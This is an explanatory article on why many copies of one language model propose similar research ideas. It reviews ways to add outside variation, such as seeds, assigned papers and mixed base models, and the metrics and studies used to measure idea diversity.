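# Adding outside variation to populations of AI research agents

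## Why many copies of one model propose similar research

A research agent is a language model with tools for doing research. It searches for papers, proposes ideas, runs experiments and drafts the results. An agent may handle the whole process, from question to finished paper, or only one stage. Agents are easy to copy. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine at once on an open problem in AI training, at about $22 per agent-hour. A population is a group like this one, made up of many agents, or many runs of one agent, working on the same field or question.

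The purpose of a population is to try many ideas. Nobody knows beforehand which direction will succeed, and nine agents that test different ideas usually reveal more than nine that test the same one. But copies of one model share a prior, a tendency fixed by training to favor some ideas over others. Asking a hundred copies the same question is equivalent to drawing a hundred samples from one distribution, so if a single idea has most of the probability, most of the copies will propose it.

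Current chat models often return a few typical answers even when many others would be acceptable, a tendency called mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of five separate requests for a joke about coffee, all of which produced the same pun. The paper attributes much of this tendency to the human ratings used in training, because raters tend to prefer familiar text.

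Groups of people produce varied ideas without trying. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) attributes this to the way knowledge is divided among people. Each person holds a small, idiosyncratic part of human knowledge, so a birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might think of a hiking app that follows bird migrations. A model learns from the writing of millions of people, but training fits one distribution to all of it. The model still has the birdwatcher's knowledge, but nothing makes one copy draw on it while another draws on a software engineer's.

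Adding randomness is not enough to fix this. Deng and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model choose each next piece of text more randomly, but this did not close the gap to human groups. Starting fresh sessions doesn't help either. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports sharply less diverse sets of ideas from sessions that each produced only one. Both experiments used product ideas, where a wrong answer has no consequences, so they are better evidence for the explanation than for the size of the problem in research.

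The other approach is to give each agent a seed, which is anything the other agents don't get, such as a set of papers, a persona, a constraint, a random string, or a problem that a person chose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a very simple example, in which each of the nine agents in the project above received a slightly different and deliberately vague prompt to keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas. Differences between agents count as outside variation when the content of those differences comes from a source other than the shared model's prior.

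### Evidence from research ideas

A 2026 comparison across twelve scientific fields tested for this problem in research ideas. It gave five agent frameworks the titles and abstracts from 11,520 sets of five papers, drawn from 155 research areas. The frameworks ranged in complexity from a single prompt to Co-Scientist, in which several agents generate, criticise, rank and merge hypotheses. Four open-weight models ran on every set and GPT-5.4 ran on a smaller sample. Together they produced 219,655 usable ideas.

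One language model first rewrote the ideas and human papers in the same short format, to keep differences in prose style from counting as differences in content. Each text was then converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the embeddings of texts with similar meaning. Breadth is the average distance between all pairs of texts in a research area, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The ideas scored 0.554 and the human papers 0.599. The gap is modest, but the human papers scored higher in eleven of the twelve fields, all except mathematics.

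One of two further measures was the share of each field's most common keywords, the top tenth by frequency in the following year's papers, that appeared anywhere in the pool of ideas. The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, compared with 36.5% for human papers that cited the same starting literature. This measure counts against an agent that pursues a good direction humans ignored, so it reflects agreement with human researchers as much as range.

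The other measure estimated impact from the citation records of the 20 human papers nearest to each idea. The ideas scored 0.387, about 21% below the 0.492 of the human follow-on papers. This is weak evidence, because the estimate's correlation with actual citations is only 0.155 when it is applied to human papers. GPT-5.4's ideas also matched the human level on this score while covering a narrower region than the human work.

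The agents in this comparison worked from seeds, each a set of five papers. Only 10.5% of their ideas raised a research question absent from the five papers, while 90.4% brought in a new method. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without such seeds. In its barest condition, each agent was told only its research area and searched the literature through 2025 itself. In automated research, a population of DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents as large as the area's set of 2026 human papers covered 36 distinct tasks and 103 methods, while the human papers covered 200 tasks and 268 methods. Assigning each agent a topic raised the agents' counts to 125 tasks and 191 methods.

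Adding more copies did much less. When Zhong and colleagues grew some populations from 300 proposals to as many as 17 times that number, the share of human ideas that the proposals matched rose gradually and then levelled off.

Research ideas can also be similar when their topics differ. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers, reconstructed the handful of earlier works behind each, and asked nine models for a new idea from the same works. The inputs therefore varied as much as the human papers did. Yet depending on the model, between 47% and 64% of the ideas were motivated by a need to connect two bodies of work, compared with 12% of the human papers. Counting the topics that a population of agents covers would not detect this kind of similarity.

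Wen and colleagues observed this narrowing among nine research agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. They used a model to sort each proposed idea into one of eleven families of methods. Agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families, notably self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. Agents that started from distinct directions stayed spread out. Because the agents shared a forum, some of the convergence may come from reading one another's findings rather than from the model's prior.

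Researchers dispute how much of the sameness measured in other settings is a defect. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported repetition within single models and similarity between different ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the baseline was too easy. It consisted of answers to unrelated prompts, and any set of answers to one question will resemble each other more than those do. Some of the effect remained in their reanalysis, and they leave open whether the larger claim holds. The comparisons of research ideas are less open to this objection because they compare the models' ideas with human work in the same area.

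### How a seed narrows each agent and widens the pool

A little information theory makes clear what a seed has to do. Let Z be the seed and Y the direction an agent proposes. The entropy of Y measures, in bits, how spread out the proposals are:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Raising 2 to the power of H(Y) gives the effective number of directions, the number of equally likely directions that would be just as spread out. Entropy then splits into two parts:

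H(Y) = H(Y|Z) + I(Y;Z)

The first part, H(Y|Z), is within-seed diversity, the average spread among agents with the same seed. The second, the mutual information I(Y;Z), is how much knowing the seed reduces uncertainty about the direction. Their sum is pooled diversity, the spread across the combined output of all seeds. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the same identity to separate diversity due to a model from diversity due to its prompts. When the quantities are expressed as effective numbers, the sum becomes a product.

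Suppose there are four possible directions and an unseeded model proposes them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits, or about 2.6 effective directions. Now suppose we use four seeds equally often, and each gives a different direction probability 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each. An agent with any one seed is more predictable than the unseeded model, with an entropy of 0.85 bits, or about 1.8 effective directions. But across the pool each direction has probability 0.25, so the entropy is 2 bits, or 4 effective directions. The choice of seed contributes the other 1.15 bits, which multiplies the 1.8 effective directions by about 2.2.

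*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines the originality of an idea as one minus the probability that a rerun under the same conditions produces it again. In the example, two unseeded agents pick the same direction 52% of the time, compared with 73% for two agents with the same seed and 9% for two with different seeds. Four unseeded agents cover about 2.0 of the four directions on average, while four agents with different seeds cover about 3.5.

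Real research ideas show the same split. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that ideas from one set of papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without papers. Ideas pooled across sets were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse under four of five ways of choosing the papers, so testing only one set would have suggested that papers reduce diversity.

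Seeds can also fail to add variety. If they don't affect what the model proposes, I(Y;Z) is zero and the pool stays at 2.6 effective directions, however different the seeds look. If all four seeds push towards the same direction with probability 0.85, each agent's range narrows with no differences between seeds to compensate, and the pool drops to 1.8. The mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the seeds, so two seeds can at most double the effective number of directions found within a seed.

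The model is crude because it treats directions as separate categories, all equally far apart, and the count depends on how finely someone divides them. The entropy figures from Chen and colleagues work out to about 6.1 effective kinds of motivation for the human papers and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models, but these numbers would change if the list had more than seven kinds. Entropy also doesn't measure quality, so a seed that sends a quarter of the agents after hopeless ideas scores as well as one that sends them after good ones.

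### Where the variation comes from

The seeds' entropy limits how much variation they can add, so their origin matters. Seeds written by the shared model all come from the same prior, and if the model writes nearly the same seed each time, the agents will have little to make them differ. For any technique, it helps to separate the mechanism that chooses for each agent from the source of the content.

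| Technique | What makes the choice | What supplies the content |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen problems | People, or a random draw from their list | People |
| Different papers for each agent | A retrieval rule or a random draw | The papers' authors |
| Papers the agent finds itself | The shared model's searches | The papers' authors, through the model's filter |
| Different base models | The operator | Another model's prior |
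| Personas, constraints or directions from a list | A random draw or the operator | Whoever wrote the list |
| Self-written personas | The shared model | The shared model |
| Random strings | A random number generator | The shared model |
| Asking for a distribution of answers | The shared model, or a random draw from its answers | The shared model |
| Withholding task details | The shared model | The shared model |
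| Random recombination of earlier ideas | A random draw | Whoever produced the earlier ideas |

Papers and human-chosen problems are the clearest candidates for outside variation, but the case for them is weaker when the agent does the choosing. Xu and colleagues point out that when an agent does its own literature search, the papers it finds are as uniform as the ideas it proposes. The uniformity comes from the searches, since the people who write the papers are as varied as ever.

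Seeds written by the model itself reproduce the skew more directly. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to work from. The pool leaned heavily towards a few directions, including self-training, much as the undirected agents had. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Self-written personas have the same problem and are only partly outside variation, because the model determines which personas exist. A persona may still act as what Deng and colleagues call a sampling cue, moving an agent to a part of the model's knowledge that it would otherwise rarely reach.

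Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, is also only partly a source of outside variation. The prompt asks for several answers with their probabilities, which brings the answers closer to the spread of the base model, the version that existed before the final training on human ratings. In creative writing, this recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The added variation therefore goes beyond what the finished model usually produces, but stays within what was already likely under the base model. A research direction to which both versions assign a low probability will stay rare.

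A random string adds randomness from outside the model, but it contains no research, so any idea that follows has to come from the model. A second base model adds content of its own, but that content may overlap with the first model's because developers train on overlapping text. *Artificial Hivemind* reports similarity between models, and to the extent that this finding holds up in the reanalysis, it limits how much a mixture of models can add.

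## How to tell whether a set of ideas covers more ground

To compare these techniques, researchers need a score for a whole set of ideas, and the choice of score can decide which technique looks best. The ideal score is coverage, the share of possible directions that the ideas reach at least once. But nobody has a complete list of the possible directions in a research field, so experiments use substitutes. Most of these measure how far apart the ideas are rather than how many directions they reach.

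### Six measures and one small example

Suppose four agents look for ways to make batteries last longer. In a varied population, they propose a new electrolyte, a better casing, a charging circuit and software that schedules charging. In a split population, two agents propose the electrolyte and the other two propose the software.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose these have only two, so each idea can be drawn as an arrow on a page. The electrolyte arrow points at 0 degrees, the casing at 30, the circuit at 60 and the software at 90. One minus the cosine similarity gives a distance of 0.13 for arrows 30 degrees apart, 0.50 for 60 degrees and 1 for 90 degrees.

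Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, scored sets of ideas in several ways at once, and the four formulas below are theirs. Mean pairwise distance is the breadth score described earlier, where n is the number of ideas and d(i, j) is the distance between two of them:

D_pair = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), over all pairs

The varied population has six pairs, three at 0.13, two at 0.50 and one at 1, so it scores 0.40.

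Nearest-neighbour distance takes only the distance from each idea to the one most like it:

D_nn = (1/n) × Σ min d(i, j), over all ideas i, with j any other idea

In the varied population every idea has a neighbour 30 degrees away, so the score is 0.13. This measure is good at catching duplicates, but a fifth idea halfway between the casing and the circuit would lower the score, even though the population would then cover more.

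A minimum spanning tree joins all the ideas with n − 1 links whose total length is as short as possible. Its dispersion is the average length of a link:

D_mst = 1 / (n − 1) × Σ d(i, j), over the links of the tree

Here the tree runs from electrolyte to casing to circuit to software, and the average link is 0.13.

Region entropy is the entropy introduced earlier, divided by its maximum, log K. Here p_k is the share of ideas in region k, and an algorithm that groups nearby embeddings usually sets the K regions:

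D_ent = −(1 / log K) × Σ p_k log p_k

The score is 1 when the ideas fill all regions evenly and 0 when they all fall into one. The varied population scores 1 when there is one region for each of the four battery ideas.

The other two measures don't need embeddings. A person or a model can read the proposals, decide which ones are the same idea, and count the distinct ideas. Or someone can draw up a grid of solution types beforehand and report the share of cells that contain at least one idea. A battery grid might have eight cells, crossing the four kinds of change with whether the solution works on batteries already in use or only on new ones. If only the software works on existing batteries, the varied population fills four of the eight. The empty cells also show which types of solution are missing, such as a charging circuit for batteries already in use.

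| Measure | Varied population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.13 | 0 |
| Spanning-tree dispersion | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Region entropy, four regions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Distinct ideas | 4 | 2 |
| Share of eight cells filled | 50% | 25% |

The split population has half as many distinct ideas but a much higher mean pairwise distance. Its ideas sit at the two extremes, so four of the six pairs are as far apart as possible, and the mean stays high despite the two duplicate pairs. Spanning-tree dispersion also rises, because one very long link outweighs two links of length zero. An operator could produce this pattern by giving half the agents one strong seed and the other half an opposite one.

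Mean pairwise distance also doesn't capture the benefit of adding agents. If a thousand agents draw from the same distribution as ten, both groups have the same expected score, even though the larger group will reach more directions.

A reference set gives a more direct estimate of coverage. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* measures the distance from each of 200 human product ideas to the closest AI idea. A low average means the AI ideas come near most of what people thought of, and unlike mean pairwise distance, this measure improves as the AI pool grows. However, it doesn't count good directions that no human in the reference set took.

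The same paper also measures coverage roughly by plotting the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. When the map is divided into a grid of 35 squares, 200 human ideas fall in 20 of them and 200 GPT-4 ideas fall in 16. These counts are weak evidence, because the squares have no meaning of their own and reducing each embedding from 512 numbers to two distorts the distances between ideas.

### Wording and meaning

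Phrasing also affects every measure built on embeddings, because an embedding reflects how a text is worded as well as what it proposes. Deng and colleagues give an example from their experiment on fitness products. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables daily to strengthen the body, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day and named four kinds. The two ideas are nearly the same, but their embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. A model's proposals for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app.

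People vary more than models in how they write, so this kind of error makes human ideas look more diverse than they are and model ideas look less diverse than they are. In this example, though, someone could reasonably call the kettlebell and the jump rope one idea (exercise equipment with sensors and an app) applied to two objects, which would justify part of the 0.71.

Deng and colleagues used categories instead of embeddings. They classified each product idea on three dimensions, with nine industry contexts (such as strength or recovery), nine psychological needs (such as convenience) and ten product forms (such as an app or a wearable). Claude proposed an initial list of categories, the researchers revised it, and GPT-4o then assigned each idea one category per dimension. The 28 categories give 9 × 9 × 10 = 810 possible combinations, which makes this a large version of the battery grid.

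Three measures of how much ground a set of ideas covers are the number of categories used, the number of combinations used, and the average number of dimensions on which two ideas differ. For example, one idea might be a coaching subscription for cardio and another a piece of smart equipment for strength, both meant to give a sense of progress. Together, these two ideas use five categories and two combinations, and they differ on two of the three dimensions.

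99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions contributed ten ideas each. The people used all 28 categories and the model used 23. They differed much more in combinations, where the people used 208 (about 26% of the grid) and the model used 89 (about 11%). Embedding measures ranked people and models in the same order, but the standardized gap (the difference divided by the spread of the scores) was roughly two to three times as large with those measures.

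Sorting ideas into categories also has weaknesses. Two quite different ideas can fall into the same cell of the grid, the sorting depends on a model's judgment, and every new subject needs a new grid.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* tested the wording explanation differently, by removing the differences in wording and measuring again. It used 400 ideas for cheap physical products for college students, 200 from MBA students and 200 from GPT-4. The students wrote with first-person stories, questions and exclamations, while GPT-4 wrote in uniform product-listing prose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote all 400 descriptions in the GPT-4 style, with instructions to add nothing and stay within five words of the original length.

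Before the rewriting, the average similarity among the human ideas was 0.193 lower than among GPT-4 ideas written without examples. Afterwards the gap was 0.154, or 80% of its original size. When GPT-4 was given six good student ideas as examples, the gap fell from 0.207 to 0.186, or 90% of its original size. Adjusting for word count reduced both gaps only slightly further.

This is good evidence that most of the gap in that experiment came from content. It's not quite decisive, because the rewriting model may have left some human style or removed some unusual content along with the style. The result is also compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding. Their participants typed ideas into an online survey, where wording may vary more than in a class assignment, and coarse categories can miss real differences that embeddings detect. People produced the more diverse ideas in both papers, but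 the papers differ on how much of the measured gap comes from wording, which probably varies with the task.

This problem affects tests of seeds as well as comparisons with people. An agent told to be a nurse, or given papers on fluid dynamics, will use different vocabulary even if it proposes the usual idea, so embedding scores can rise with no gain in coverage. Rewriting all ideas in one format before measuring them, as the comparison across twelve scientific fields did, removes at least some of this effect.

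### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claim that language models give similar answers is based on embedding similarity, and the argument over it shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of measure and baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 26,000 real user queries that allow many good answers, such as requests for a motto or a short story. For 100 of these queries, the researchers sampled 50 responses from each of more than 70 models.

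In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a query was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar responses to a query came from about eight different models on average. Rewording the query made little difference. Across 42 models, the average similarity was 0.82 for responses to the same query and 0.78 for responses to paraphrases of it.

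In the paper's main example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. Their answers seemed to form two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

The 2026 reanalysis tested this account on new responses from 15 models and on responses that the original researchers shared. A language model read each text and recorded what the text compared time to. In the shared responses, 90% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief, and 3.3% to weaving. Many rarer comparisons brought the total to 144, or 78 without one model that answered in long lists.

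The description of two clusters was wrong, but the corrected analysis still doesn't show diverse responses. They contain 144 distinct ideas, which is a lot, but the most common idea accounts for 90% of responses, so the set is even more concentrated than the two-cluster description suggested. Both numbers matter to someone running a population of agents, because the less common ideas show that the models can reach something else, and the 90% share shows how rarely they will do so unprompted. Time was also among the least diverse of the twelve topics in the reanalysis, which made it an unusually favorable example for the original claim.

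The more general objection, raised earlier, is that *Artificial Hivemind* set its null too low. A null is the level of similarity to expect if nothing unusual is going on. The paper based its null on answers to unrelated prompts, whose median similarity is only about 0.11.

The reanalysis therefore looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Their median similarity was 0.70 when a language model decided which ideas differed, and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The range of similarities that the original paper reported between models starts at 0.71, which is about the same as the similarity between two different ideas for one prompt.

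Some of the effect remains under this stricter test. In the original data, pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The count of eight models is harder to interpret. Completely distinct models would give a count of 1 and indistinguishable models about 22, but nobody has measured the count for 25 truly diverse writers.

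The two papers also disagree about remedies. *Artificial Hivemind* tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing words that its inventors had promoted as increasing diversity. It found that 61% of pairs still exceeded 0.8 and called for fixing the problem in training. The reanalysis objects that no one has shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is little evidence about other methods that leave the model unchanged.

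The reanalysis tested one such method by comparing a plain request for a metaphor with five alternatives, on 12 topics and 15 models. The alternatives included asking for an unexpected source of inspiration, and asking the model to work out what most models would write and then do something else. Each alternative beat the plain request in 80% to 92% of the comparisons. The strongest told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Its pooled embeddings spread over an effective 120 dimensions, compared with 44 for the plain request.

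The number of ideas hardly changed, though. When a language model sorted the responses by their core idea, the effective number of ideas went from 3.3 to 4.0, a change well within chance. The most common idea fell from 48% of the responses that the model could classify to about 35%, but the share it could not classify roughly doubled, which makes both results less certain. Prompting clearly raised measured diversity in this experiment, but it is much less clear whether it raised coverage.

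The dispute leaves the larger question open because neither paper has a human baseline. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does it constantly may be reproducing a human habit. The reanalysis began to collect human answers but dropped them on suspicion that most came from language models. It also did not measure whether the more diverse metaphors were good. A research proposal is also very different from a one-sentence metaphor, because agents read papers and have many more choices to make.

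### What a convincing test needs

A test of seeds should compare equal numbers of ideas, because most measures of coverage grow with the size of the set. Deng and colleagues found that in random groups of ten ideators with ten ideas each, people used about 59 combinations and the model about 40. With all 99 ideators, people used 208 and the model 89, so the human lead grew from about 50% to more than 130%. An experiment with a handful of agents may therefore understate how much a seed helps in a large population.

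Ibrahim and colleagues handle this by generating 150 outputs under every condition and scoring random subsets of every size from 1 to 150. They can then measure how many outputs a technique needs to match the diversity of 150 ordinary ones. That number is more useful to an operator than a difference in cosine distance.

Equal compute also matters because some techniques have a model write a first batch of ideas, then show it that batch and ask for different ones. If a comparison counts only the compute for the final batch, it leaves out compute that the operator of a research population could have used to run more agents. Ibrahim and colleagues counted the tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, for every step, including planning and discarded drafts. On stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, the techniques that rewrote earlier ideas still produced diverse sets, but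 their advantage shrank.

The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that a seed works, researchers should compare seeded agents with unseeded ones that use the same model, question and budget. To show that a population of agents is narrow, they should compare its ideas with those of people working on the same question.

Quality needs a separate measure because the additional ideas may be worse. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found that potential customers were less willing to buy products based on human ideas that were further from the nearest GPT-4 idea. Automatic quality scores can also measure something other than quality. Ibrahim and colleagues scored slogans by how little they reused each other's phrases, which is closer to another measure of diversity than to quality, so they repeated the analysis with a language model as judge, and again without the slogans.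 The quality of research ideas is even harder to measure, because the real test is to carry them out.

Finally, the result should hold under more than one embedding model. The models should rank the techniques in the same order, but their scores are not on the same scale. In the reanalysis, the same metaphors had an average similarity of 0.81 under OpenAI's model and 0.83 under Google's. Even if the rankings agree, both models may be sensitive to wording in the same way, so it also helps to read the proposals and count the distinct ideas.

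## Mixing different base models

Copies of one model propose similar research because they share a prior, so one remedy is to use several models. The two main ways to do this are pooling and mixed search. In pooling, each model works alone on the same question, and the operator combines their ideas at the end. In a mixed search, the models work on one collection of solutions, usually computer programs. One model writes a program, another rewrites it, and the search keeps or discards versions based on an automatic score. Researchers call a model that rewrites solutions this way a mutation operator, because it makes altered copies of them, much as mutation does in evolution.

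Pooling only combines what each model would have proposed on its own. A mixed search can also find programs that no model would have proposed alone, because a model may improve a program that it would never have written from scratch.

Both designs depend on how much the models' priors differ, and overlapping training text limits that difference. If two models favor the same direction, their pooled ideas will be skewed towards it, and in a search each model's changes will tend to move the other's programs back towards it.

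The earlier example with four directions shows when a second model helps. The model in that example proposed the directions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives about 2.6 effective directions. Suppose we add a second model that is just as narrow but most often proposes a different direction, with probabilities 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. If we use the two models equally often, the pool has 3.3 effective directions.

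Now suppose the second model has the same favorite as the first but a weaker preference for it, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The second model alone has 3.2 effective directions, but the pool has only 3.0, so dropping the first model would give more variety. A test of mixing should therefore compare the mixture with the best single model in it, not only with the average one.

### Pooling ideas from separate models

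*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* tested pooling ideas from different models on its usual task, inventing cheap products for college students. Four models from different companies wrote 2,000 ideas each. The researchers pooled 25 random ideas from each model and measured the mean pairwise distance among the 100.

| Source of the ideas | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.773 |
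| Pool of the four models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |

The paper treats the pool as equal to the human ideas, because the difference of 0.010 is not statistically significant (p = 0.092). But the confidence interval runs from 0.022 below the human score to 0.002 above it, so a small deficit remains likely. The pool's lead over GPT-4 Turbo is only 0.007, and their confidence intervals overlap.

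The pool's score still understates how different the models were from one another, because it includes pairs of ideas from the same model. A set of 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs. Here 1,200 of them join two ideas from one model, and 3,750 join ideas from different models. The four models average about 0.736 alone. If the same-model pairs in the pool have that average distance, and x is the average for cross-model pairs, then:

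0.763 = (1,200 × 0.736 + 3,750 × x) / 4,950

This gives x ≈ 0.772, which is estimated from the published averages, not measured directly. If it is right, two ideas from different models were about as far apart as two human ideas, and adding more models of the same kind would not have raised the pool's score much further, because the score approaches 0.772 as the share of cross-model pairs grows.

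Some of that distance may come from wording, because each model has its own style. The test that used ideas rewritten in a uniform style covered only the student and GPT-4 ideas. The models are also old, released between April 2024 and February 2025, and current models may not differ from one another by the same amount.

The experiment shows more clearly how much the choice of a single model matters. The least diverse model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.495 because a large share of its ideas were desk organizers. No one could have predicted this from its release date or its use of step-by-step reasoning, since DeepSeek R1 came out in the same month, also reasons step by step, and scored 0.752. Temperature had a much smaller effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 moved GPT-4o from 0.618 to 0.679, and settings above 1 often produced nonsense. Pooling barely beat the best model here, but it would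 have protected an operator who couldn't know which model was best from relying on a poor one.

The evidence on research ideas is less encouraging. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), the twelve-field comparison described earlier, also measured the distance between ideas from different models in the same research area. It averaged 0.570, compared with 0.554 for the AI ideas overall and 0.599 for human papers. Switching models therefore closed about a third of the gap between AI ideas and human papers. A pool of ideas from several models would close less of it, because the pool also contains pairs from the same model.

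One of the five models, Qwen3-35B-A3B, scored 0.572 without any mixing, slightly more than the cross-model average. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score, 0.518, on a smaller sample. Ideas from different agent frameworks were 0.572 apart, so changing the framework varied the ideas about as much as changing the model.

There are at least two possible reasons why mixing models helped less here than with product ideas. The models all started from the same sets of five papers, which may have pulled them towards the same topics. Tang and Yang also put all the ideas into one format before measuring them, which removed differences in style. Such differences may have inflated the distances between different models' product ideas. If so, the product experiment overstated the benefit of pooling.

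### Choosing which models to mix

The best choice of models seems to change from question to question. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 open-weight models on 1,000 requests that have many good answers, such as one for a simple way to remember the formula for the tangent. Each model gave 50 answers per request.

Their score, diversity coverage, combines variety and quality. A classifier removes duplicate answers, and another model rates each remaining answer from 1 to 10. The score is then:

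diversity coverage = (sum of the ratings of the distinct answers) / (the sum if all 50 answers were distinct and had the top rating)

If 40 of the 50 answers are distinct and their average rating is 3, the score is 120 out of 500, or 24%.

The best single model averaged 23.8%. Picking the best model for each request in hindsight would have given 33.0%. No model led consistently, and on 30% of requests none was ahead of the rest by 5% or more. Liu and colleagues trained a router, a small classifier that reads the request and predicts which model will do best. It scored 26.3%, achieving about a quarter of the possible improvement. A router trained on one style of prompt did not work for others. When the models gave one answer at a time instead of a list, it scored 14.8%, below the best single model's 18.5%.

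Surprisingly, a version of OLMo 2 with only one billion parameters scored best on average. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 distinct answers with an average quality of 5.0 and scored 20.8%. A metric that adds up ratings can favor many mediocre answers over fewer good ones. That may be reasonable for memory aids, but it is a poor fit for research proposals, because someone has to test each one.

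Splitting the 50 answers between the two models with the best averages gave no improvement on held-out requests. The researchers also varied the number of models on ten requests, keeping the total at 50 answers. When they chose the best combination for each request in hindsight, the score was 35.4% with one model, 36.1% with two and 24.3% with all 18. They conclude that mixing more than two models does not help.

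That conclusion applies when the user already knows which models suit the question. When the researchers picked models at random, the score rose from 20.9% with one model to 24.3% with ten. Up to five models, the gain came from more distinct answers, which rose from 35.9 to 39.1. Beyond five, the number of distinct answers fell slightly, and the rest of the gain came from higher average quality. The test used only ten requests, too few to trust the exact numbers, but the pattern fits the worked example above, where adding a model helped or hurt depending on what the other one already covered.

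Using models from different companies may not reliably provide different priors. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 26 models from eight companies for hypotheses based on recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They found no evidence that models from the same company resembled each other more than models from different companies did. They suggest this is because designs, training text and later training methods have largely converged across the industry.

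Whether a model reasons before answering made more difference. Models that answer without reasoning produced the most similar hypotheses, while reasoning models differed more both from one another and from the non-reasoning models. This suggests including several reasoning models in a mixture, though o3-mini's desk organizers suggest that the "reasoning" label alone isn't a reliable guide.

### Several models in one search

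The best evidence for mixing comes from a programming game. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) had models write programs for Core War, in which short programs share a simulated computer memory and try to crash each other while staying running themselves. A program's fitness depends on how long it survives and how many opponents survive alongside it.

The search keeps a grid of program types, like the grid of battery ideas in the previous section. One axis combines a program's length with how long it survives, and the other is the share of memory it touches. Each cell holds only the fittest program of that type found so far. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a program. Because a simulator runs every program and measures what it does, two programs that differ only in how they are written land in the same cell, which avoids the wording problem that affects embeddings.

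Each of the four nodes has its own model and its own grid. In every round, a node calls its model 62 times. In about one call in ten, the model writes a new program from scratch. In the rest, it alters a program picked at random from the grid. The simulator runs the resulting program against a set of opponents, and the program enters the grid if its cell is empty or if it is fitter than the program already there.

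At the end of the round, each node sends its fittest program to the other three nodes. Each recipient adds the program to its set of opponents, and also to its grid if the program belongs in an empty cell. From then on, a model may alter programs that originated with a different model.

Donaghy and Rastogi compared three conditions with nearly equal numbers of model calls. In the mixed condition, four nodes ran GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one model per node. In the same-model condition, all four nodes ran the same model, and the researchers repeated this with each of the four models. In the solo condition, a single node had 250 calls per round, compared with 248 for the four nodes combined in the other conditions. After the four-node runs, the researchers merged the nodes' final grids and kept the fittest program in each cell.

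They also report a QD-Score (short for quality-diversity), which adds up the fitness of the programs in all filled cells:

| Condition | Coverage | QD-Score |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four nodes with the same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four nodes with different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four nodes using the same model filled slightly fewer cells than one node working alone, so dividing the work and exchanging the winners did not widen the search by itself. When the four nodes used different models, they filled over 20 percentage points more of the grid.

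The exchanged programs give more direct evidence of the cause. Programs from a different model were more likely to be of a type the receiving node lacked. In the mixed condition, between 42% and 48% of the programs a node received belonged in cells it had not yet filled. In the same-model condition, this share was 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 9% and 14% for the other three models.

These results call for caution because the experiment rests on few runs, and one of the solo results has no spread, which suggests it comes from a single run. The paper's QD-Score results are also contradictory. The mixed condition is well ahead in the results table, but a figure caption puts the same-model condition first through the final round. Both show the mixed condition with the highest coverage, so the coverage result is more reliable. Even without this contradiction, QD-Scores are harder to compare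 because fitness depends on the opponents, which change during a run.

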